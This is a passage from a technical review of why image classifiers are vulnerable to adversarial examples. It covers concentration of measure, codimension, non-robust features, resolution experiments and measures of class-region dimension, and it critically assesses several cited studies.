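An equivalent form of this calculation guarantees that some changes to an image won't alter the class it is given. The stored images and their negatives define the flat sides of a solid. The program multiplies the new image by a constant and finds the point of the solid nearest to the result. The stored images whose sides meet at that point vote on the class. Every other input whose nearest point lies on the same face is classified by the same stored images, so it gets the same answer. These inputs form a region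 that can extend very far in some directions, so the classifier withstands some changes with a large L2 length.

They tested this on MNIST digits scaled to an L2 length of 1, with 10,000 stored images, and reached about 97% accuracy. They compared it with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The smoothed network's guaranteed accuracy fell below 10%, the level of guessing, at a change of length about 0.06. They also attacked the smoothed network with changes that stayed inside the subspace classifier's guaranteed regions. The smoothed network's actual accuracy fell below 10% at about 0.4, while the subspace classifier's answers stayed the same.

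This comparison favours the subspace classifier, because the attack used only changes that cannot affect it. An unrestricted attack found changes that fooled it. For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied the method to features computed by a network instead of pixels, and left open whether small pixel changes could alter those features. The classifier shows how known structure can provide a guarantee, but it has not solved the problem for photographs.

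### Distances between classes and measured concentration

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images of different classes in four standard datasets are separated by much more than the changes researchers usually allow in attacks. If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest image withstands every change to those images smaller than r. The paper also describes proof-of-concept networks that are both accurate and robust on some of these datasets.

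However, the smallest distance in a sample can be misleading in high dimensions. For example, 50,000 random points in the unit cube with d = 3,072 can be divided into two classes by whether their average coordinate exceeds 1/2. Even the closest two points are about 21 apart, so the sampled classes look well separated. Yet a typical point is only about 0.2 from the boundary between the classes, and new points can fall arbitrarily close to it. Distance concentration would therefore produce wide gaps between sampled images even if the classes themselves had no gap between them.

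Pal and colleagues ran a similar calculation on the CIFAR-10 test images and noted that it applies only to those images. Their main argument for separation relies on people's judgement that a small change to a clear picture of a dog does not make it a picture of a cat. The set of clear dog pictures must therefore be some distance from the set of clear cat pictures. This argument also covers unseen pictures, but it does not quantify the distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the combined condition generally intractable to check on real images.

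Estimates of concentration face the same difficulty with samples. Suppose we look for a set that contains 1% of 50,000 images and lies far from the rest. Tiny balls around any 500 of the images would seem to work, because hardly any other sampled image is near them, even if the true distribution is highly concentrated. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) avoided this by searching only a limited collection of sets, and Prescott and colleagues considered only sets on one side of a hyperplane. If a simple set is far from the rest of the sample, it is more likely to be far from new images too.

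Their results, described above with the spheres, therefore support the possibility of robust classifiers better than the smallest distances do. But these estimates ignore the labels, so *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* finds it unsurprising that trained networks fall far short of the estimated limit.

### Directions that leave the data surface

If robust classifiers exist, we need to explain why training does not find them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point to the codimension, which is the number of independent directions that lead away from the data surface (the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension). A network trains only on points on the surface, but to be robust to changes of length ε, it must classify correctly throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface.

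Adversarial training covers balls around the training points, and they proved that these balls fill very little of the tube when the codimension is high. For n training points on a surface of intrinsic dimension m and m-dimensional volume V, the share of the tube inside the balls is at most about

(2π/(d − m))^(m/2) · ε^m · n / V.

Two flat squares with sides of length 20 illustrate this. Balls of radius 1 centered on a grid of 225 points in each square cover both squares. But the balls contain at most 3.5% of the tube at d = 100 and 0.35% at d = 1,000. Most of a high-dimensional tube's volume is close to its outer edge, and a point there is inside a ball only if it is almost directly above a training point.

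Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on these squares, placed 2 apart, using adversarial training with changes of L2 length 1. Shorter changes still caused errors, and the length needed fell as the researchers added coordinates that were zero in all the data. More training points helped, but networks trained on 6,498 points were still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. Moving a point along one of the unused coordinates adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so it does not change which training point is nearest.

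A network has no such protection. When an input is zero in every training example, ordinary gradient training never changes the first-layer weights attached to it, so they keep their random starting values. An attacker can use thousands of these weights at once. As with the enlarged digits, a penalty on large weights would probably reduce this fragility.

In a second experiment, the classes were two circles with radii of 1 and 3, and ordinarily trained networks again became less robust as the codimension grew. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of the attacks. At codimension 100, 96% were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, only slightly more than the roughly 92% expected of random directions. The direction straight towards the other circle is also perpendicular, so the angle does not show whether an attack used the extra coordinates.

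On MNIST, attacks of L-infinity size 0.5 reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier still got 78% of the same images right. But those attacks had been designed for the network. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled that classifier but not the network, although some of the altered digits had begun to look like the digit the classifier named.

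Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the most robust boundary depends on the norm used to measure changes. For concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, the best boundary for L2 changes is 0.15 from each sphere. At d = 500, the best boundary for L-infinity changes comes within about 0.033 of the inner sphere in L2 distance. A network trained to resist one kind of change may therefore be fragile to another, even if the training worked perfectly.

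### Predictive features that people do not use

In the high-codimension explanation, fragility comes from directions about which the data contain no information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of it comes from directions that do contain information. They call any function of the input a feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the right class, and non-robust if a small, deliberate change to the input can destroy or reverse that correlation.

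Suppose the first coordinate averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second coordinate differs less between the classes but predicts the class better, because it varies so little within each.

| Coordinates used | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the worst change of L2 length 0.2 |
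|---|---|---|
| First only | 84% | 79% |
| Both, weighted for best accuracy | 98.7% | 9% |

Training for accuracy alone will choose the second classifier. Ilyas and colleagues analysed this kind of model in general and traced its vulnerability to a mismatch between L2 length and the natural scale of variation in the data. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries also use directions in which the data vary little, but the tilt barely improves accuracy.

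To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, almost every label now looked wrong. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Test accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
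|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures and help to predict their class. The last row is especially convincing because all images in a class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people see would have learned to give wrong answers.

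In another experiment, they constructed images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy and considerable robustness on the original test set. When they used an ordinary network to construct the images, the newly trained network was accurate but hardly robust. This suggests that fragility depends on the training images as well as the training method. However, an adversarially trained network had selected the features, so the robustness did not come from ordinary training alone.

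Two objections limit the conclusion. Gabriel Goh found that some visible features leak into the randomly relabelled set, but they account for only a small part of the accuracy, and the version with fixed labels avoids the problem. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples have another cause. Non-robust features are therefore a better explanation for attacks that transfer between networks than for attacks in general.

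*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) favours a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The network does this by giving features directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so each overlaps slightly with the others. Small changes to many features could then add up to a large false signal for one, as small pixel changes add up in a linear classifier.

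Even a training method that aimed directly at robustness might fail for lack of computing time. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and can be identified from a limited number of examples. An ordinary accurate classifier is easy to compute for these problems, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find a robust one. Such algorithms use the data only through estimated averages. The theorem concerns specially constructed problems, and it is unknown whether classifying photographs resembles them.

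## The same images at four resolutions: does fragility grow with dimension?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large pictures to several sizes to vary d without changing what the pictures show. They found that real image classes are localized, that networks become easier to fool as d grows, and that both effects become stronger at higher resolution.

### The pictures, the networks and the attack

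The study used three collections. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator. The researchers shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so d ranged from 12,288 to 480,000.

They tested four networks at each size. Three were convolutional networks (MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50) already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The fourth was a small new classifier on top of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text; CLIP's weights stayed fixed. Each network came in four versions: one without a defence, one with adversarial training, one that compressed every input as a JPEG file, and one that first ran every input through a noise-removing program. This made 64 trained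 networks per collection and 192 in all. Each was given pictures of only one size.

The attack followed the gradient in small steps until the network gave a wrong answer. The researchers computed the mean squared error (MSE) per coordinate between the original picture and the altered one. They measured robustness as the MSE within which the attack succeeds on 90% of the pictures the network had classified correctly. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an MSE of 0.0001 means a typical change of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels on the 0–255 scale.

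### Measuring how localized a class is

To estimate the volume that a class occupies, the researchers fitted a box around its images. They aligned the box with the class's principal components, because a box aligned with the pixel axes would be far too large. From the volume they computed a rate

λ = −ln(volume) / d,

so the volume is e^(−λd) and the typical side of the box (the geometric mean of all the sides) is e^(−λ).

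Such a box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. The researchers therefore used smaller images for this measurement, from 32 to 96 pixels a side, and produced at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. The table gives the average rate over the classes of each collection.

| Collection | 32 pixels (d = 3,072) | 48 pixels (d = 6,912) | 64 pixels (d = 12,288) | 96 pixels (d = 27,648) |
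|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.054 at 96.

Rates this high make the theorem for the unit cube useless. If a class lies entirely inside its box, its peak density U is at least e^(λd), so the theorem can guarantee at most that a change of L2 length ε succeeds with probability

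1 − e^(λd) · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

With λ = 0.80 and d = 3,072, the first exponential is e^2,458. The expression stays negative, and therefore uninformative, until ε is about 28, but two random points in the cube are typically only 22.6 apart. With the VegSeed rate at 96 pixels, ε would have to reach 160, and the longest diagonal of the cube is 166. For the theorem to be informative about changes as small as those that fooled the networks, λ would have to be below about 0.002.

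### How far to trust the boxes

Each box contains the images used to fit it, but new images of the same class may fall outside. If we fix a direction in advance, a new image falls outside the range of 30,000 earlier ones about once in 15,000 cases. At 96 pixels there are 27,648 directions, so if an image's positions along them were independent, only about 16% of new images would be inside the box.

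Fitting the directions to the same images also makes the box too small. When images barely outnumber dimensions, the data look narrow in some directions by chance. For independent points that follow a bell curve, this alone would raise λ by about 0.03 at 32 pixels and 0.4 at 96. The effect is probably larger here, because in VegSeed and Food-30 the 30,000 images of a class come from only a few hundred originals. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the extra images as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

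These problems affect the exact rates more than the conclusion. Doubling every side of a box lowers λ by only ln 2, or 0.69, so the VegSeed rate at 96 pixels would still be 2.2. At 32 pixels it would fall to 0.11, and the theorem would still give no information about changes shorter than about 10.

The rise of λ with resolution is harder to interpret. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as a picture gets larger, so the images vary very little in more and more directions, and each of these directions makes the box thinner. In the extreme case, copying pixels makes λ infinite without changing what the pictures show. The rate for VegSeed as a whole, with all classes in one box, also rose, from 0.43 to 2.31. Most of the localization at 96 pixels is therefore common to all the classes and does not measure the distance between them, which matters more for robustness.

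### Fainter changes that are longer in total

The next table shows the most robust of the 16 networks for each collection and size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published the MSE values, given here in millionths. The L2 lengths of the changes are calculated from these values as √(MSE × d).

| Pixels a side | Food-30: MSE | L2 length | VegSeed: MSE | L2 length | ResynthDB: MSE | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
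| 64 | 316 | 2.0 | 667 | 2.9 | 71.1 | 0.9 |
| 128 | 149 | 2.7 | 100 | 2.2 | 37.5 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 86.5 | 4.1 | 73.6 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 56.8 | 5.2 | 43.2 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE needed fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB. On Food-30, the typical change to a coordinate fell from 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9.

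Yet the L2 length of the change on Food-30 rose from 2.0 to 5.2, so the nearest errors the attack found were farther away in the larger images. Attacks became easier only in the sense that each coordinate had to change less, and the attacker had 39 times as many coordinates to change.

The appropriate measure depends on the question. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that comparisons between image sizes should hold constant the ratio of the change's length to the picture's length, because the eye probably responds to something like this ratio. Shrinking a natural photograph leaves its average squared pixel value about the same, so the picture's L2 length grows as √d. From 64 to 400 pixels per side, it grows 6.25 times, while the change needed on Food-30 grew only 2.6 times. By this standard, the larger pictures are more fragile. However, the theorems about concentration of measure limit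 the L2 length of the change itself, which did not shrink on Food-30.

For the best networks in all three collections, the fall in MSE was between those expected in two simple cases. If the L2 length stayed constant, the MSE would fall by a factor of 39. This is roughly what Daniely and Mehalel proved for random convolutional networks. If larger pictures were only copies of smaller ones and training found the most robust classifier at each size, the MSE would not fall at all, as the pixel-copying theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies. ResynthDB was closest to the constant-length case.

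The trend holds for individual networks, not only for the best network at each size. For all 16 combinations of network and defence on Food-30, the MSE fell at each increase in resolution, by a total factor of 5 to 28. On ResynthDB, it fell by a factor of 6 to 342. In seven of the 16 combinations on ResynthDB, the L2 length also fell, so the nearest errors moved closer by both measures.

### What else changed with the size of the pictures

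Shrinking a picture removes detail, so the network did not have quite the same information at every resolution. This matters most for ResynthDB, where a generator's traces may be faint, fine patterns. A network can use them at 400 pixels, but they may be gone at 64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect of dimension may be stronger when a task depends on weak cues. The faint cues may also cause much of the fragility themselves, because a small change can erase or imitate them.

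The adversarial training also differed between picture sizes. The attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. If each step had an L2 length of 0.01, as is usual, no training change was longer than 2, whatever the size of the picture. A length of 2 is an MSE of 326 millionths at 64 pixels but only 8 millionths at 400. The networks for large pictures would therefore have been trained on much fainter changes, which could explain part of their lower robustness. It cannot explain the results for undefended networks, whose MSE on Food-30 fell by a factor of between 6.5 and 28.

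Pretraining may also affect the comparison, though it is probably not the main cause of the trend. The three convolutional networks had learned from ImageNet photographs, typically at fixed sizes of a few hundred pixels a side. Images 64 pixels wide look quite different, with much smaller objects, so the networks had to change more to handle them. If this mismatch explained most of the trend, we would expect robustness to change direction near the original training size, but on Food-30 it declined steadily through all four sizes.

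CLIP is a special case because it resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) shows that shrinking a picture by any method based on weighted averages, such as averaging blocks of pixels, cannot increase the L-infinity size of a change. An attacker who alters the full-size picture can therefore do no more than one who alters the shrunken picture by the same L-infinity size. Block averaging cannot increase the MSE either, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares.

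Going from 256 to 400 pixels should therefore have given an attacker on CLIP little or no advantage. Yet the MSE needed to attack the undefended CLIP classifier on Food-30 fell from 1.11 to 0.61 millionths. CLIP's resizing is not exact block averaging, which may explain some of the fall, but part of it probably has another cause, such as sharper pictures after resizing. This makes the CLIP results weak evidence about input dimension. They also affect the table above, because the most robust network for ResynthDB at 400 pixels was CLIP with JPEG compression. If the attack altered the picture after resizing, the L2 length for that entry was 0.7 instead of 1.2.

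### Other experiments with resolution

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, found the same trend in a simpler test. They trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet images of 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side, and averaged the results over 30 training runs. From the smallest images to the largest, the ambient dimension grew 25-fold, while the estimated intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. Accuracy was about 99% at every resolution, but attacks of a given L-infinity size succeeded more often on larger images.

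Their MNIST test controls the content even better, because adding a grey border to each digit raises d but leaves the digits and all distances between images unchanged. The L2 length of the perturbation needed to fool the network still fell as the border grew, then levelled off. The border pixels never vary in training, so an attacker can exploit the weights attached to them, as with the unused coordinates in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment.

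Haldar and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the change an attacker needs to fool a two-layer network trained to convergence on clustered data. As the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows, the limit on the change's L-infinity size goes to zero, while the limit on its L2 length levels off. This matches the results for the grey borders and roughly matches those for ResynthDB, but on Food-30 the L2 length kept rising.

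*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized the images in three standard datasets. Robustness tended to fall as the images grew, but very small images were also less robust against most of the attacks.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) describes networks adversarially trained at 224 pixels and tested at other sizes. All had their highest robust accuracy at 256 or 288 pixels. For one large network, robust accuracy under changes of L-infinity size 4/255 rose from 56.1% at 224 pixels to 57.3% at 256. Under changes of size 8/255, it fell from 30.4% at 224 pixels to 27.9% at 320.

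These results are compatible with those of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. Robust accuracy counts every test picture, so it improves when a network classifies more unaltered pictures correctly, and the large network's ordinary accuracy rose by one percentage point at 256 pixels. The MSE measure leaves out pictures that the network gets wrong before any alteration. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues included those pictures, they noted that networks for larger pictures could be more accurate under very small changes, even though they failed sooner as the changes grew. The step from 224 to 256 pixels also raises d by only 31%, compared with a 39-fold increase in their experiment.

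### Forcing a chosen wrong answer

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues repeated the attacks, this time aiming for a chosen wrong class. Averaged over the possible targets, this took 2.2 to 3.9 times the MSE needed to cause any wrong answer, or about 1.5 to 2 times the L2 length. The hardest target in each collection took 3 to 6.5 times the MSE. These targeted attacks also needed less MSE in larger pictures.

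Their theorem for the unit cube predicts that the extra L2 length needed to choose the class vanishes in relative terms as d grows. The average ratio did fall on Food-30, from 3.6 to 2.6, and on VegSeed, from 3.8 to 2.3, but on ResynthDB it rose from 3.5 to 3.9. The theorem derives this prediction from a fixed limit on the extra length, whereas on Food-30 the extra length grew from about 1.7 to 3.2. That growth does not contradict the theorem, because the images do not meet its condition on peak density, but it makes the falling ratios only weak support for the theorem's explanation.

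### Whether larger pictures have to be more fragile

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images, or the properties of deep networks. Block averaging gives part of the answer. Suppose a classifier for 256-pixel pictures averages each 4 by 4 block and passes the result to the best Food-30 network for 64 pixels. Averaging cannot increase the MSE of a change, so fooling this classifier takes at least as much MSE as fooling the small network, which is about 316 millionths, provided the averaged pictures closely resemble the 64-pixel ones in the experiment. Fooling the best network trained directly on 256-pixel pictures took only 86.5 millionths.

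Having more coordinates therefore did not make the loss of robustness per coordinate inevitable. The averaging classifier would be less accurate on unaltered pictures, though, as networks for smaller pictures typically were. Using the extra detail without becoming more fragile is harder. The results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues on full-size photographs suggest that adversarial training can do this at least in part.

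## How much of the input space a network assigns to each class

In the explanations so far, fragility comes from the number of input coordinates, the spread of the data, or weights that training leaves uncorrected. In March 2026, three researchers proposed that it depends instead on the dimension of the regions a trained network assigns to its classes. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs that a network assigns to it with high confidence. For example, if the threshold is 90%, a CIFAR-10 network's perceptual manifold for "cat" contains every possible 32 by 32 picture that the network classifies as "cat" with confidence above 90%, including pictures that look like static.

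The estimates of intrinsic dimension given earlier suggest that photographs of cats vary in perhaps a few dozen ways. If the network's cat region extends in thousands of directions, it probably contains exponentially more pictures than people would call cats. The researchers call this mismatch exponential misalignment. They argue that it also explains adversarial examples, because a region that extends in almost every direction passes close to every picture, including those of dogs.

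### Sampling a region and measuring its dimension

Nobody can list the pictures in such a region, so the team searched for them. Each search starts from noise, in which every coordinate is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The program then takes small steps along the gradient of the network's confidence in the chosen class, keeps every value between 0 and 1, and stops as soon as the confidence exceeds 0.9. On CIFAR-10, a million searches for each region gave a million sample points.

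The first measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances of the sample along its principal components, the ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The ratio equals k when k of the variances are equal and the rest are zero. Small variances add little to it, so with ten variances of 1 and the other 3,062 equal to 0.001, the ratio is only 17, although the points vary in all 3,072 directions.

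The second measure resembles the method of Pope and colleagues, but uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the points are spread evenly over m dimensions. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the point, so the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds x is x^(−m). Fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives an estimate of m.

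In high dimensions this estimate is far too low unless the sample is extremely large, because the formula assumes that neighbours are close together. If a million points are spread evenly through the unit cube at d = 3,072, the nearest neighbour of a typical point is still about 21.5 away, and the method gives a dimension of about 480 instead of 3,072. The team therefore treated its two-neighbour values as lower bounds.

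For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the class regions had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a ratio of about 10. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had ratios above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. The ratio for CLIP, which matches pictures with written descriptions, exceeded 135,000 and was just as high when the description was made of random letters.

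### Robust networks have lower-dimensional regions

The hypothesis predicts that robust networks have class regions of lower dimension. The team tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, leaving out defences that work by making gradients useless. Higher robust accuracy went with lower dimension on both measures. The next table gives published values for four of the networks, with robust accuracy for changes of L-infinity size 8/255.

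| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio of class regions | Appearance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | noise |
| 43.2% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | noise |
| 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | some recognizable horses and dogs |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | some recognizable deer, dogs and horses |

Averaged over all ten classes, the most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250 and a two-neighbour estimate of about 150, compared with about 10 and 24 for real images. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

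The second row fits the hypothesis less well than the overall trend does. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 43%, yet the frog region still had almost the full number of dimensions. Robustness can evidently improve a lot with little reduction in the number of dimensions, at least for some classes.

The team also compared the main directions of variation in each region with those of real images. Even for the most robust networks, the two sets matched only slightly better than random directions would, so a region with a lower dimension does not necessarily have the right shape.

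### The ellipsoid model

To explain why a high-dimensional region should be close to everything, the researchers replaced it with a filled m-dimensional ellipsoid inside the d-dimensional cube. The ellipsoid's centre and the starting point are both random points in the cube, so each coordinate adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance between them.

In the d − m directions that the ellipsoid lacks, the point has to travel the whole way. In the other m directions, it only has to reach the ellipsoid's surface. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's m radii, the expected squared distance is about

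(d − m)/6 + (√(m/6) − R)²,

where the second term counts as zero if R is larger than √(m/6). In the researchers' example, the result falls from about 500 to about 50 as m rises. Setting R to 16, the distance from the centre of the cube to a typical point in it, gives similar numbers for d = 3,072.

| Dimension m of the ellipsoid | Expected squared distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 22.6 |
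| 250 | 470 | 21.7 |
| 1,000 | 345 | 18.6 |
| 2,000 | 184 | 13.6 |
| 3,060 | 45 | 6.7 |

The team compared this with the distances its searches had covered. The squared distance fell from about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension towards zero for those of highest dimension. The model correctly predicts the direction of this trend, but not the size of an adversarial change. A change of 8/255 in every coordinate has an L2 length of 1.7, while the model predicts a distance four times as large even for a region with 3,060 dimensions.

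A high dimension also does not guarantee that a region is close to a random point. A cube with sides of 0.1 in the middle of the unit cube has all 3,072 dimensions and a participation ratio of 3,072, because shrinking a set equally in all directions does not change the ratio. But a random point of the unit cube is typically 13.7 away from the small cube.

A region's volume is a better guide than its dimension to how close it lies to typical points, because measure concentrates in the cube. By the formula used earlier for attacks that aim at a chosen class, even a region that fills only 10^−61 of the cube lies within 6.7 of at least half of all points, whatever its shape. That is as close as the ellipsoid with 3,060 dimensions. The hypothesis would have stronger support if the team had estimated the regions' volumes, but it measured only their dimensions.

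### How much of the starting noise remains

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has dimension d, whether the network is robust or fragile. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so if a picture is above the threshold, all pictures within some tiny distance of it in every direction are too. The two measures can differ between networks only because they describe a sample of the region, and the sample depends on where the searches start.

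Pure noise gives similar values without any network. In a million pictures of pure noise, chance makes the measured variances slightly unequal, so the participation ratio is about d/(1 + d/1,000,000) rather than d. At d = 3,072 that is 3,063, almost exactly the value reported for the standard network. At d = 150,528 it is about 131,000, close to the values for ResNet-50 and CLIP. The two-neighbour estimate for pure noise is about 480, also close to the published lower bound of 470 for the frog region with a participation ratio of 3,016.

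Noise images need so little change before a standard network classifies them confidently that the finished samples are still almost entirely noise, so both measures give the dimension of the noise. In an informal check, a critic started the searches from images of one uniform colour, which have three dimensions because they differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue. The participation ratio was about 3 and the two-neighbour estimate was about 13, in agreement with the calculation.

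The same critic objected to using photographs as a stand-in for human perception. People also recognize a cat in a grainy photograph, or one surrounded by static, and such pictures vary in far more ways than clean ones. By adding such noise, the critic raised both measures to about 250, roughly the participation ratio of the most robust networks, for pictures that people can still identify.

The high values for standard networks show that, for each class, almost every noise picture is close to a picture that the network confidently assigns to that class. But the dimension was supposed to explain this closeness, so the argument is nearly circular. Robust networks force the searches to travel farther, so the samples lose more of their original noise, which may explain part of the link between dimension and distance.

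Noise is a fair substitute for photographs, at least for measuring distance. For the class "truck", the team repeated the searches from real images of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise, and the networks ranked in much the same order. However, the distance from a photograph to another class's region is close to what robust accuracy already measures, so we would expect the two to be correlated whether or not dimension has any effect.

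The confidence threshold may also bias the results towards the hypothesis. Robust networks tend to be less confident than standard ones. On ImageNet, their confidence in correctly classified images is typically 60% to 70%, whereas standard networks are often at least 85% confident. The ImageNet threshold was 80%, so many ordinary photographs fall outside the robust networks' perceptual manifolds. Using the same threshold for both therefore selects a more extreme set of pictures for a robust network than for a standard one.

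CIFAR-10 coordinates have a variance of about 0.06, so the squared distance from a noise image to an ordinary photograph is about 450. The searches against the most robust networks ended farther away, at about 600. Either photographs of the class seldom reach 90% confidence, or the searches stopped far from the nearest point of the region. The team describes its distances as upper bounds.

### Cause and correlation

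Measurements of 18 existing networks, however precise, could not establish that a lower dimension makes a network robust. Adversarial training directly pushes the boundary away from the training images, and smaller class regions may be a by-product. A better test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional class regions without using adversarial examples, and then attack them. The researchers suggest that training could reduce the dimension, but none of the networks they studied was trained for this.

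*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* proposes a different cause, the speed of training. Gradient descent learns quickly along directions in which the data vary a lot and slowly along the others. For a simple linear model, a direction with a ten-thousandth of the variance takes about ten thousand times as many steps. If the classes overlap along the high-variance directions, a robust classifier also needs the low-variance features, and training may stop long before the classifier has learned them. If so, large class regions would result from unfinished training.

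### Cutting the input space with random planes

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues measured the dimension of class regions in another way in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022). Two of these researchers also took part in the 2026 work. The 2022 method relies on the fact that two flat surfaces normally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In three-dimensional space, for example, two random lines normally miss each other, but a line and a plane normally meet.

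To estimate the dimension of the region a network assigns to a class, researchers started from a training image of a different class, chose k random directions, and used a gradient search to change the image only along those directions. They found the smallest k at which the search typically reached 50% confidence in the target class, then subtracted it from the input dimension d to get the region's dimension. For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, where d is 3,072, all ten regions had dimensions above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were typically enough to reach any class.

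This result does not depend on noise left over in a sample, and the choice of starting images made no difference. But it still depends on both the region's dimension and how close the region is to the starting image. For a flat boundary, the √(d/m) formula of Fawzi and colleagues implies that an attacker with 72 random directions needs a change only about 6.5 times as long as an attacker with all 3,072. If the boundary is very close, such a change is easy to make. The quantity Fort and colleagues define is the angular size of the region as seen from the starting image. A solid ball has all d dimensions, but by this measure it would count as having only about d/4 when seen from a point two radii from its centre.

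However, networks with *higher*-dimensional regions lost less accuracy when the researchers added Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05 to the test images, or applied 15 other kinds of corruption. This comparison covered only two classes because the measurements took so much computation. The regions also had more dimensions in wider networks and with more training images, and fewer when the training labels were shuffled. Averaging the answers of several networks was an exception, because it improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

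Both findings can be correct. The 2022 comparison concerned random damage to images, and the 2026 one concerned deliberate attacks on networks mostly built to resist them. The thresholds and the definitions of dimension also differed. But if the dimension of a class region can rise with one kind of robustness and fall with another, it is unlikely to be the cause of both.

### The volume of the decision boundary

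Another approach is to measure how much decision boundary there is near the data. The boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so its "volume" corresponds to the length of a curve in a plane or the area of a surface in ordinary space. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate it with a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. For a smooth surface and a small distance ε, all the points within ε of the surface fill a volume of about

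2ε × volume of the surface.

Curvature adds terms in ε³ and higher powers, which are negligible if ε is small enough.

To estimate the left-hand side, they pick 100,000 random points in a chosen region and apply one step of the fast gradient sign method to each, with an L-infinity size ε of 0.0003 to 0.003. The share of points whose class changes estimates a lower bound on the share within ε of the boundary, because the attack can miss a nearby boundary. If 5% of the points change class, the standard error is 0.07 percentage points in any number of dimensions.

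Weyl's formula requires L2 distances, but the attack uses L-infinity distances. Burfitt and colleagues argue that for a random flat boundary in high dimensions, the ratio of L2 to L-infinity distance is almost constant, so comparisons between networks are unaffected. They give the ratio as √(2/π), or about 0.8, which cannot be right because the L2 distance is never less than the L-infinity distance. The correct value is about √(2d/π), or 44 at d = 3,072. Their conclusion still holds for randomly oriented boundaries, but if a network's boundary depends mainly on a few pixels, the ratio is smaller, which distorts the comparison.

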